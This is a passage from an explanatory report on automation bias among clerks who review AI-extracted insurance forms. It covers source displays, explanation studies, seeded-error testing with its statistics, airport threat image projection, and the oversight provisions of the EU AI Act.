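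Some participants liked finding the relevant text without reading the whole document. Another complained that the highlighting almost never marked the part containing the answer. Both reactions point to a weakness of the method when the AI's answer is wrong. The sentences most similar to that answer may be the ones that seem to support it, so a reader who goes straight to the highlighted text can miss the sentence that contradicts it.

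The struck-out policy adds a difficulty because the system can display the passage either as a picture of the uploaded page or as the text its converter produced from that page. The following comparison is an inference from how such software works, since the highlighting experiment used ordinary documents.

| What appears beside the form | The crossed-out clause | The red boiler note on the next page | The estimate uploaded as an invoice |
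|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Converted text of the matching passage | Looks like a clause in force | Hidden | Hidden unless the passage includes the heading |
| Picture of the matching passage | Pen stroke visible | Hidden | Hidden unless the picture includes the heading |
| Pictures of all the pages | Pen stroke visible | Visible | Heading visible |

Showing converted text may be worse than showing no source at all. A clerk who compares "Burst pipes: covered, limit £10,000" with a clean sentence offering cover for burst pipes up to £10,000 will find that they match. The check gives the clerk more reason to feel confident, but the pen stroke disappeared before the system produced either text. A clerk who checked an invoice against a scan from one of the faulty Xerox machines would have the same problem. A converter that preserves markings would help with some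 Word files, but not with a line drawn by hand.

A picture of the clause shows the pen stroke because it was taken before the conversion. It doesn't show the boiler requirement, because the form has no field for that requirement and the system therefore has no value to link to a source. A display that links each value to a passage can help with commission errors, but it does little for omission errors unless the clerk also looks at the rest of the document.

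A clerk who sees a picture instead of the converted text has a chance to notice the pen stroke. The clerk could still overlook it, as some participants seem to have overlooked the extra bathrooms in the flats, or assume that the system took it into account.

Suppose a picture beside each field cuts the time for a check from five minutes to one, or from 1 unit to 0.2. Checking every form then takes 200 units per thousand documents. If clerks catch all the errors, the total is also 200, less than half the 418 for a perfect detector with five-minute checks. Quick checks of every form can also catch ordinary mistakes, which a perfect detector does not flag.

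If each check takes one minute, checking is better for the insurer than accepting everything as long as clerks catch at least 27% of the errors. They would have to catch about 71% to do better than the perfect detector. If the display used converted text instead, the clerks would miss the 18 errors from out-of-scope documents, and the total would be at least 560. It would probably be higher, since a digit that the converter misread would be wrong in both the form and the displayed text.

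Reading a long policy may take more than one minute. The display that is quickest to read shows a small picture of one clause, while the most informative one shows every page and takes the longest. An insurer could ease this tradeoff between speed and information by showing the clause beside the field and small images of all the pages along the edge of the screen, where red ink would stand out even when small. The insurer would have to test whether busy clerks notice it.

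### Explanations and heat maps

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people tried two common kinds of explanation meant to show why an AI gave its answer. Half of them judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the rest guessed a person's profession from an online biography. They answered 16 questions alone and then again with an AI.

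For half of these questions, the AI's answer came with a feature-based explanation, which showed how much each fact or word counted for or against that answer. For the other half, participants saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, along with the AI's prediction and the right answer for each. The AI was right on 62.5% of the questions because the researchers deliberately included extra mistakes.

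| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy with feature-based explanations | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Accuracy with similar examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong, feature-based explanations | 18% | 23% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong, similar examples | 38% | 49% |

The last two rows come from the researchers' counts of individual answers. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw feature-based explanations did worse than they had alone, while those who saw examples did about as well as they had alone. The experiment shows that examples worked better than features, but the feature-based explanations may not have caused the overreliance. Every participant saw an explanation with the AI's answer, and the answer alone might have had the same effect.

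Participants described their thinking as they worked, and their comments help explain the difference. Several said that coloured words drew their attention away from the biography, and one complained that the highlights made them "think less". Participants could more easily set the examples aside until they had formed an opinion. When the examples showed that the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, many participants concluded that it might be wrong again.

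This warning seems to have been very effective. Across both tasks, when the AI's prediction was wrong and it had also been wrong about both examples, participants answered correctly 20 times out of 23. When its prediction was wrong but it had been right about at least one example, they answered correctly only 14 times out of 55. The AI was never wrong about both examples when its prediction was correct, so the warning produced no false alarms in this small experiment.

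The struck-out policy would probably not trigger it. The software would use the converted text to look for similar cases, and the nearest ones would be typed policies that the system had read correctly, so the clerk would see two correct predictions. In the experiment, when the AI was wrong but both examples showed correct predictions, participants gave the right answer only 9 times out of 33. An example-based explanation might therefore reassure the clerk when the system has misread the policy.

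Pictures of the example documents could be more useful. A clerk who saw two clean policies beside one covered in red ink would easily notice the difference. Chen and colleagues mention earlier studies in which people detected an AI's errors by noticing that its examples differed from the case in front of them. A clerk who reads the headings might likewise notice an estimate between two invoices.

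The participants were also unusual in that nearly three-quarters of them used machine-learning tools often or considered themselves experts. The instruction to think aloud may have made them more careful than they would be at work.

A heat map marks the areas of an image that most influenced the AI, just as coloured words mark the influential parts of a text. In an experiment published in 2023, Jabbour and several of the same colleagues gave clinicians predictions from a model deliberately biased to rely on irrelevant details. The clinicians' diagnoses were correct 61.7% of the time with the predictions alone and 63.9% with heat maps added. This improvement of 2.2 percentage points is small, given that heat maps are supposed to reveal such faulty reasoning.

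For the household policy, a heat map would probably colour the words "burst pipes". The clerk could see that the system had used the correct clause but not that it had missed the pen line through it. If the colours were laid over an image of the original page, the clerk might spot the line, but because of the image rather than the colours, and heavy colouring could even hide it. An explanation built from the converted text can't reveal the line because that text doesn't include it.

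Explanations also take time to read. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking the AI's output much easier than doing the task unaided. A bar chart of the words that counted towards "covered" doesn't meet this condition, because the clerk could read the clause itself in less time.

### Teaching people where the system fails

A clerk who can see the original page on the screen still needs to know that the system ignores pen strokes. In 2023, Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested written descriptions of this kind, which explained how well the AI performed on particular groups of inputs. The 225 participants looked for fake reviews or classified satellite images and birds. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people recognise the AI's failures and by encouraging them to follow it where it was more accurate than they were.

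Also in 2023, Mozannar and colleagues developed software that finds those groups of inputs by searching past decisions for places where people rely on an AI too much or too little. A language model describes each group in words, and new users learn the resulting rules in a lesson before they start work. In experiments on recognising objects in images and answering questions, this could make people and AI more accurate together.

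The method depends on records of past cases with known answers. If the insurer's records include only a handful of marked-up policies, or count the wrong forms as correct because nobody complained, the software cannot learn the rule. The insurer could add the rule by hand after testing the system on marked-up policies, but it would still not know about kinds of document it had never thought to test.

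People can learn that an AI makes mistakes without learning which mistakes it makes. In 2024, He, Bharos and Gadiraju ran a debugging experiment with 234 people, in which participants examined an AI's weaknesses as a form of training. The training was meant to help people rely on the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong, but they relied on it less overall, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses so early. After a training session full of memorable failures, an insurer's clerks could easily end up checking more typed invoices without getting better at recognising an estimate.

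Practice on typical cases has the opposite weakness. Bondi and colleagues trained participants on ten photographs, nine of which the AI had classified correctly, and asked them to describe the AI's strengths and weaknesses. Seeing one error in ten gives people a fair idea of how often an AI fails but very little idea of which cases it fails on. The insurer would do better to show clerks pairs of documents, such as a clean policy and the same policy with a clause crossed out, along with the identical forms the system returns for both. The clerks would then learn that they can't detect such differences from the form alone.

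In the experiment with similar examples, participants who had worked with machine learning sometimes discounted a prediction because the biography had an unusual format, reasoning that AI does badly with rare cases. They relied on the original text and their existing general idea of when such systems fail, without a warning or explanation that pointed to the format.

Training does not help a clerk who sees only the completed form. Training and a picture of the page therefore depend on each other, and an experiment that tested either one alone could find no benefit. Training also goes out of date when the system changes. Clerks will keep opening policies unnecessarily if an update lets the system read pen strokes. If a new converter drops the text in page headers, clerks who learned to look for red ink will have no reason to check the headers.

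## How to test for this bias before and after deployment

An insurer that has added pictures of each page and trained its clerks still doesn't know whether the clerks catch more errors. Its launch test didn't measure this, because it involved no clerks and no out-of-scope documents.

### Why an accuracy test cannot reveal the bias

Adding clerks to the launch test would not help much, because the test uses supported documents and so contains few wrong forms. A clerk who approves every form unread and one who checks every form perfectly will both approve a correct form, and their approvals look identical in the records, so only wrong forms distinguish them. Under the invented figures, the system makes an error on 2% of supported documents, so the first clerk gets 98% of them right and the second gets 100%. On out-of-scope documents, the first clerk gets 40% right and the second still gets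 100%.

A system's accuracy is also a poor guide to how well people work with it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed patients from written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access seem to have used it too little, which an accuracy test would not have revealed either. Sánchez recommends measuring people's performance directly, with and without the system.

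### Building the test

The insurer needs wrong forms that look right, produced from documents that a clerk might really receive. It could build a test in six steps:

1. List plausible unsupported documents. Clerks and brokers can suggest many of them, and past uploads will supply more. The list should cover deliberate misuse as well as accidents.
2. Run each document through the real system. Keep it only if it passes the format check and the system returns a neat form that is wrong or leaves out something important.
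3. Pair each bad document with a supported twin that differs from it as little as possible.
4. Start each clerk on a run of ordinary documents that the system has processed correctly.
5. Seed the bad documents among the ordinary ones that follow, at a low rate and in random positions.
6. Assign each clerk at random to one version of the interface, then compare the versions.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes a framework for testing systems that read invoices, bank statements and similar documents. The features it says a test should cover include stamps, handwriting and credit notes, which record money owed back to the customer. The insurer's list might include these pairs:

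| Unsupported document | What the form gets wrong | Supported twin |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with the burst-pipes clause crossed out | "Burst pipes: covered" | The same policy without the pen stroke |
| Policy with a red note about boiler inspections | No mention of the boiler | The same policy without the note |
| Estimate for a new ceiling | Amount due £4,180 | Invoice for the finished ceiling |
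| Credit note from a repair firm | Amount due £600 | Invoice for £600 |
| Invoice stamped "PAID" | Amount due £950 | The same invoice without the stamp |

The system returns the same form for both documents in a pair, so a clerk can tell them apart only by looking at the upload or reading a warning. If clerks query the clean policy as often as the struck-out one, they may be suspicious of all burst-pipe claims and may not have noticed the pen stroke. Each clerk should see only one document from each pair, because seeing both would reveal the difference being tested.

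The wrong forms should be the system's own mistakes, since errors that a manager makes up could be easier or harder to spot. But by keeping only wrong forms, the insurer measures the share of errors that clerks accept, and has to combine this with how often such errors arise. If clerks accept 70% of the seeded errors, the share of all uploads that end as accepted errors of this kind is about

0.03 × 0.60 × 0.70 ≈ 1.3%

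Someone also has to decide the right answers before the test starts. Lonkar recommends that two people label the most important fields independently and then settle their disagreements. Lonkar also recommends keeping "ambiguous" as a possible answer. For a borderline document, such as a policy with a clause ticked in pencil, asking a supervisor may be the right response.

The run of correct forms matters because a good record is one reason people stop checking. Under the invented figures, about one upload in 33 is out of scope, so starting with 30 ordinary documents would be realistic. If a clerk's first document of the day were covered in red ink, the clerk might be unusually careful for the rest of the test.

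One group of clerks should get a blank form and fill it in from the document. Suppose 70% of clerks who see the completed form accept "Burst pipes: covered", while 15% of the unaided group write the same answer. The completed form accounts for about 55 percentage points, and the remaining 15 reflect how hard the policy is to read. Without the unaided group, the insurer couldn't distinguish automation bias from a difficult document. The same clerks couldn't easily work both with and without the completed form, as the pathologists did for Rosbach and colleagues, because a clerk might well remember a policy with red ink all over it.

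### What to record

Lonkar distinguishes four outcomes of a human review. Applied to the insurer's documents, they look like this:

| Outcome | Policy pair | Estimate pair |
|---|---|---|
| Error caught and corrected | Clerk removes the cover for burst pipes | Clerk refuses payment and asks for an invoice |
| Error accepted | Clerk approves the cover | Clerk approves £4,180 |
| Correct output needlessly changed | Clerk removes the cover from the clean policy | Clerk refuses a valid invoice |
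| Case escalated | Clerk asks a supervisor whether the change is valid | Clerk asks a supervisor whether to pay |

Lonkar's framework is theoretical, and no reviewers took part in developing it. It lacks a category for a clerk who notices a problem but replaces one wrong answer with another, for example by cutting the limit for burst pipes to £5,000 when the policy no longer covers burst pipes. The insurer should count these cases separately, because a clerk who noticed the ink but misunderstood it needs different help from one who never saw it. The insurer should also score each problem on a document separately, since a clerk might correct the cover and still miss the boiler requirement.

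The insurer should also record how often clerks escalate the supported twins, because a clerk who sends every form to a supervisor will accept no errors but do no useful work.

A very short review time can show that a clerk didn't check, since nobody can read a 20-page policy in eight seconds. A long review time is harder to interpret, because the clerk may have been on the phone.

The insurer should also find out whether the clerk identified the document as the problem. A clerk who rejects the £4,180 because it seems expensive for a ceiling has stopped a bad payment without realising that the document is an estimate, and would probably approve a cheaper estimate. Clerks could give a reason in their own words whenever they change or escalate a form, because a menu that included "handwritten changes" would show them what to look for.

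An interface can make clerks more suspicious without making them any better at telling right forms from wrong ones. Airport security researchers face the same difficulty with people who inspect baggage, and *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out their four possible outcomes in the terms of signal detection theory. A standard measure from that theory is

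d′ = z(share of wrong forms questioned) − z(share of right forms questioned)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Suppose clerks with one interface question 50% of wrong forms and 5% of right ones, while clerks with another question 74% and 16%. The second group catches many more errors, but d′ is about 1.64 for both. The second interface has only made clerks readier to object. That may still be worthwhile, but the insurer could have achieved it by telling them to be more suspicious.

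Combining all these measures into one score would be a mistake. Lonkar proves that a weighted average can always rank a system above one that does better on the most important measure. For example, an interface that scores 1 on nine measures and 0 on catching errors averages 0.90, which beats an interface that scores 0.85 on all ten. Lonkar proposes setting a separate limit for each critical error and rejecting any system that exceeds one, however good its average.

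The limit is a matter of judgement. Lonkar also derives a rule for when a review is worth its cost:

q < 1 − r − c ÷ L

Here q is the chance that the output is right, r is the chance that an error remains after the review, c is the cost of the review and L is the cost of an error. For an out-of-scope document, q is 0.40 and c ÷ L is 0.05, so a review is worthwhile if r is below 0.55. Clerks could therefore accept almost 92% of the errors and the reviews would still pay for themselves. An insurer that wants most of these errors caught has to set a much stricter limit on r.

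### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose the insurer seeds 60 errors and clerks accept none of them. The true acceptance rate may still be above zero. If clerks accept a share p of such errors, the chance of seeing no acceptances in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound, U, is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 60 trials, U is 4.9%. A common statistical shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of trials and here gives 5%. Lonkar calculates that showing a rate is below 0.1% takes about 2,995 trials without an error.

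If clerks accept one of the 60 errors, the upper bound rises to about 7.7%. If they accept 12, the best estimate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 32%.

Comparing two interfaces takes more seeded errors than checking a single very good one. The insurer needs about 95 independent seeded errors per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 60% to 40%, and about 290 per version for a fall from 30% to 20%.

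The insurer may also want a result for each kind of document, since clerks could catch every pen stroke and miss every estimate. Showing that acceptance is below 5% for each of five kinds takes 59 errors of each kind, or 295 in total, if clerks accept none. But with five separate 95% bounds, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the insurer can allow each bound a 1% risk, which raises the requirement to 90 errors of each kind, or 450 in total.

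All of these figures assume that the trials are independent, and repeated judgements by the same clerk are not. A clerk who has spotted one crossed-out clause knows to look for the next, and one who never opens the upload will miss them all. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The table gives the upper bound when clerks accept none of 60 seeded errors.

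| Clerks | Seeded errors each | Upper bound if ρ = 0.3 | Upper bound if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 30 | 2 | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 12% | 26% |
| 3 | 20 | 28% | 63% |

Testing three careful clerks would therefore show very little about an office of 60. The insurer can't estimate ρ from a test in which nobody accepts an error, so it is safer to spread the seeded errors over many clerks than to guess ρ. The insurer should also vary the documents. Lonkar warns that treating invoices from one supplier's template as independent can make results look much more certain than they are. Similarly, if every clerk saw the same struck-out policy, the results would mainly reflect that policy.

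### The cost of waiting and the risk of hurrying

At the natural rate of 3%, the insurer would need about 2,000 documents to include 60 out-of-scope ones. Spread over 30 clerks, that is about 67 documents each, two of them out of scope. Collecting 60 wrong forms from ordinary work would take longer, about 3,300 uploads, because the system gets 40% of out-of-scope documents right. Someone would also have to examine every upload to find the wrong forms.

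The insurer could reduce the test to 600 documents by making one in ten bad, but people search differently when they expect to find something. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people find a smaller share of targets when these appear in 2% of images than when they appear in 50%. At the lower rate, they also raise fewer false alarms and decide more quickly that nothing is there, which suggests that rarity makes them less willing to report a target. They also look at fewer of the objects in each image.

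*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts the 50% prevalence typical of laboratory tests with breast screening in North America, where about three or four women in every thousand have cancer.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, compared how often radiologists miss cancers when cancer is rare and when it is common. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work than in the session. The session also differed from normal work in other ways, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole difference.

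These people searched images, whereas the clerks decide whether to approve forms. If the effect carries over, a test in which one document in ten is bad will make the clerks look better than they are. The insurer could check by giving some clerks one bad document in 33 and others one in ten. If both groups accept about the same share of errors, later tests can use the higher rate.

### Seeding during live work

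A test before launch can't show what clerks will do after six months of mostly correct forms. Airports have long tested screeners during their normal work with a system called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, give several reasons for using threat image projection: it makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, and measures how many threats they find. At many airports, EU rules require that screeners with too low a detection rate take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work.

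Screeners at the European airport in the study found 88% of the planted threats. The researchers then had 51 screeners rate how realistic 600 of the images were. This sample deliberately included extra missed threats. After correcting for that, the researchers found that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

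Screeners could learn to look for signs of a planted image instead of looking for threats. If they caught every unrealistic image, for example, their detection rate for the realistic ones would be

(0.88 − 0.34) ÷ 0.66 ≈ 82%

The researchers didn't measure how often screeners used such clues, so this is only an illustration. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the method serves its purpose, because screeners found two-thirds of the images realistic.

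An insurer could make the same mistake. If one manager crosses out every clause with the same red pen, or numbers all the fictitious claims from the same series, clerks will soon recognise the tests. Altered copies of real documents, with new names and amounts, would be more convincing, and a few clerks outside the test could first rate how realistic they look. The seeded files should also arrive the same way as real ones. In interviews before the main study, nine screeners reported no clues outside the image, such as a delay or a noise from the computer.

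Threat image projection shows that an organisation can plant known cases in routine work, record every response and act on the results. It doesn't measure automation bias, because it tests whether people can find an object in an image and doesn't give them a wrong answer to reject.

Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 documents a week. Seeding five out-of-scope documents a week would raise their share from 3% to about 3.5% and provide 60 trials in 12 weeks. Each seeded document would need a hidden marker that stops any payment after the clerk has decided. The clerks should know that some documents are seeded, but not which ones. The insurer must also choose when to tell the clerks their results. Immediate feedback may teach them to spot pen strokes, but later results will then reflect that training.

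The results are more reliable for the office as a whole than for any one clerk. A clerk who accepts 20% of seeded errors on average has about a 16% chance of accepting one or fewer, or seven or more, in a set of 20. An insurer that copied the airports' retraining rule would therefore need many trials per clerk.

American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes Leigh Coney, a consultant who also suggests seeding. Coney recommends that companies periodically put errors into AI outputs, track whether reviewers catch them and share anonymous results with the team. Coney also recommends rotating reviewers and having them record their confidence before and after checking, since high confidence with low accuracy would indicate a problem. The article names no bank that does these things. It also reports a survey of 230 US bank professionals, in which 34% chose automation bias as the greatest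 human risk to their AI safety framework, more than chose any other answer.

Coney also suggests auditing outputs for errors that reviewers missed. Audits can find kinds of bad document that nobody thought to seed, but they take far more work than seeding. If clerks accept 70% of the errors on out-of-scope documents, 1,000 uploads will contain about 13 accepted errors of this kind. An auditor would need about 83 hours to find them all, at five minutes per upload. A small random audit each month could find new kinds of document for the insurer to seed.

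Lonkar recommends introducing a system in stages, starting with "shadow mode", in which it processes real documents but its outputs affect nothing. This would give the insurer genuine mistakes to use in the test, though it can't reveal automation bias because no clerk acts on the forms. Lonkar would also require a new evaluation after any change to the model, the text converter, the prompt or the threshold for sending cases to people. The insurer should also repeat the evaluation after any change to the clerks' screen.

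### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act does not require companies to seed errors, but several of its provisions for high-risk systems concern the same problem. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, according to its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This differs from validated scope, which also depends on testing. If a provider claimed in a brochure that its system could read "any insurance policy", that would broaden the intended purpose but would not improve the system's ability to read crossed-out clauses.

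Article 13 requires the provider's instructions for use to describe the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also specify the input data. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system (the deployer) to follow those instructions. To the extent that the deployer controls the input data, it must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. A deployer that lets customers upload anything may have only partial control.

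Article 14 requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention the bias.

These duties would probably not cover the insurer's household claims system, even if the insurer operated in the EU. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes insurance only where AI assesses risk or sets prices for individuals' life and health cover. The duties would be more likely to cover a system that reads medical letters to price life insurance, and those letters might well include a diagnosis that a doctor has crossed out.

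*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices that EU safety law already covers. A provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

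Another amendment concerns the AI literacy duty, which is not limited to high-risk systems. Providers and deployers must take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. By 2 September 2027, the European Commission must also publish guidance, with a voluntary template, on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale. That guidance could recommend seeded tests, but the regulation doesn't require it to.

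### Whether awareness can be a testable duty

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that a provider can't meet Article 14 just by putting a paragraph about automation bias in the manual. The article requires effective oversight, so someone has to assess whether the measures work. The paper also argues that deployers share the responsibility, since they control workload, training and staffing, which influence the bias as much as the interface does. The Act doesn't explicitly say that the responsibility is shared, so a deployer could argue that it belongs to the provider alone.

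Proving a breach would be difficult, partly because awareness is a state of mind. Courts regularly infer intent in criminal cases, but a single bad approval is rarely enough to show that automation bias caused it, since the clerk may have been tired or misread the policy. Re-creating the decision as an experiment would be slow and expensive. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, courts will probably rely for now on experts who review the working conditions and records, including decision time stamps.

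The article considers whether a standardised test could make this easier. Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure unconscious social bias, but they still disagree about how well it predicts behaviour. A test of general susceptibility to automation bias could have the same weakness. The insurer's test partly avoids this problem because it records what clerks do with the forms they handle every day.

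A seeded-error test doesn't measure awareness, however. Clerks may explain automation bias perfectly and still approve the struck-out policy, or may catch the error without having heard the term. A regulator that wanted a testable duty could instead set a maximum share of seeded errors that reviewers may accept. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* suggests that testing each oversight arrangement this way might be the "gold standard", but doubts that lawmakers or standards bodies would want to impose the cost on every high-risk system. Its cheaper alternative is a checklist of known causes and remedies, which psychologists would verify.

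If a company chose its own seeded documents, it could meet a maximum acceptance rate by picking easy ones, such as a policy with a red cross through every page. It could also pass by encouraging reviewers to reject anything doubtful, which would harm people with valid claims. The rule would therefore need to have someone independent choose the documents and to limit how often reviewers change correct outputs.

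Some decisions also have no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* gives the example of a hiring system whose provider considers a result fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, but a reviewer could still reasonably judge the process fair, so nobody could say whether approving the result was an error. Documents are usually easier, since whether a clause is in force is a matter of fact that an insurer can normally check with the broker.

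The Act could also exclude systems in which the bias matters a great deal. Under Article 6, a provider can conclude from its own assessment that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. If reviewers accept almost everything the system returns, that conclusion is wrong, but Article 14 still won't apply. A seeded test before launch would provide evidence of whether reviewers properly check the system's outputs.
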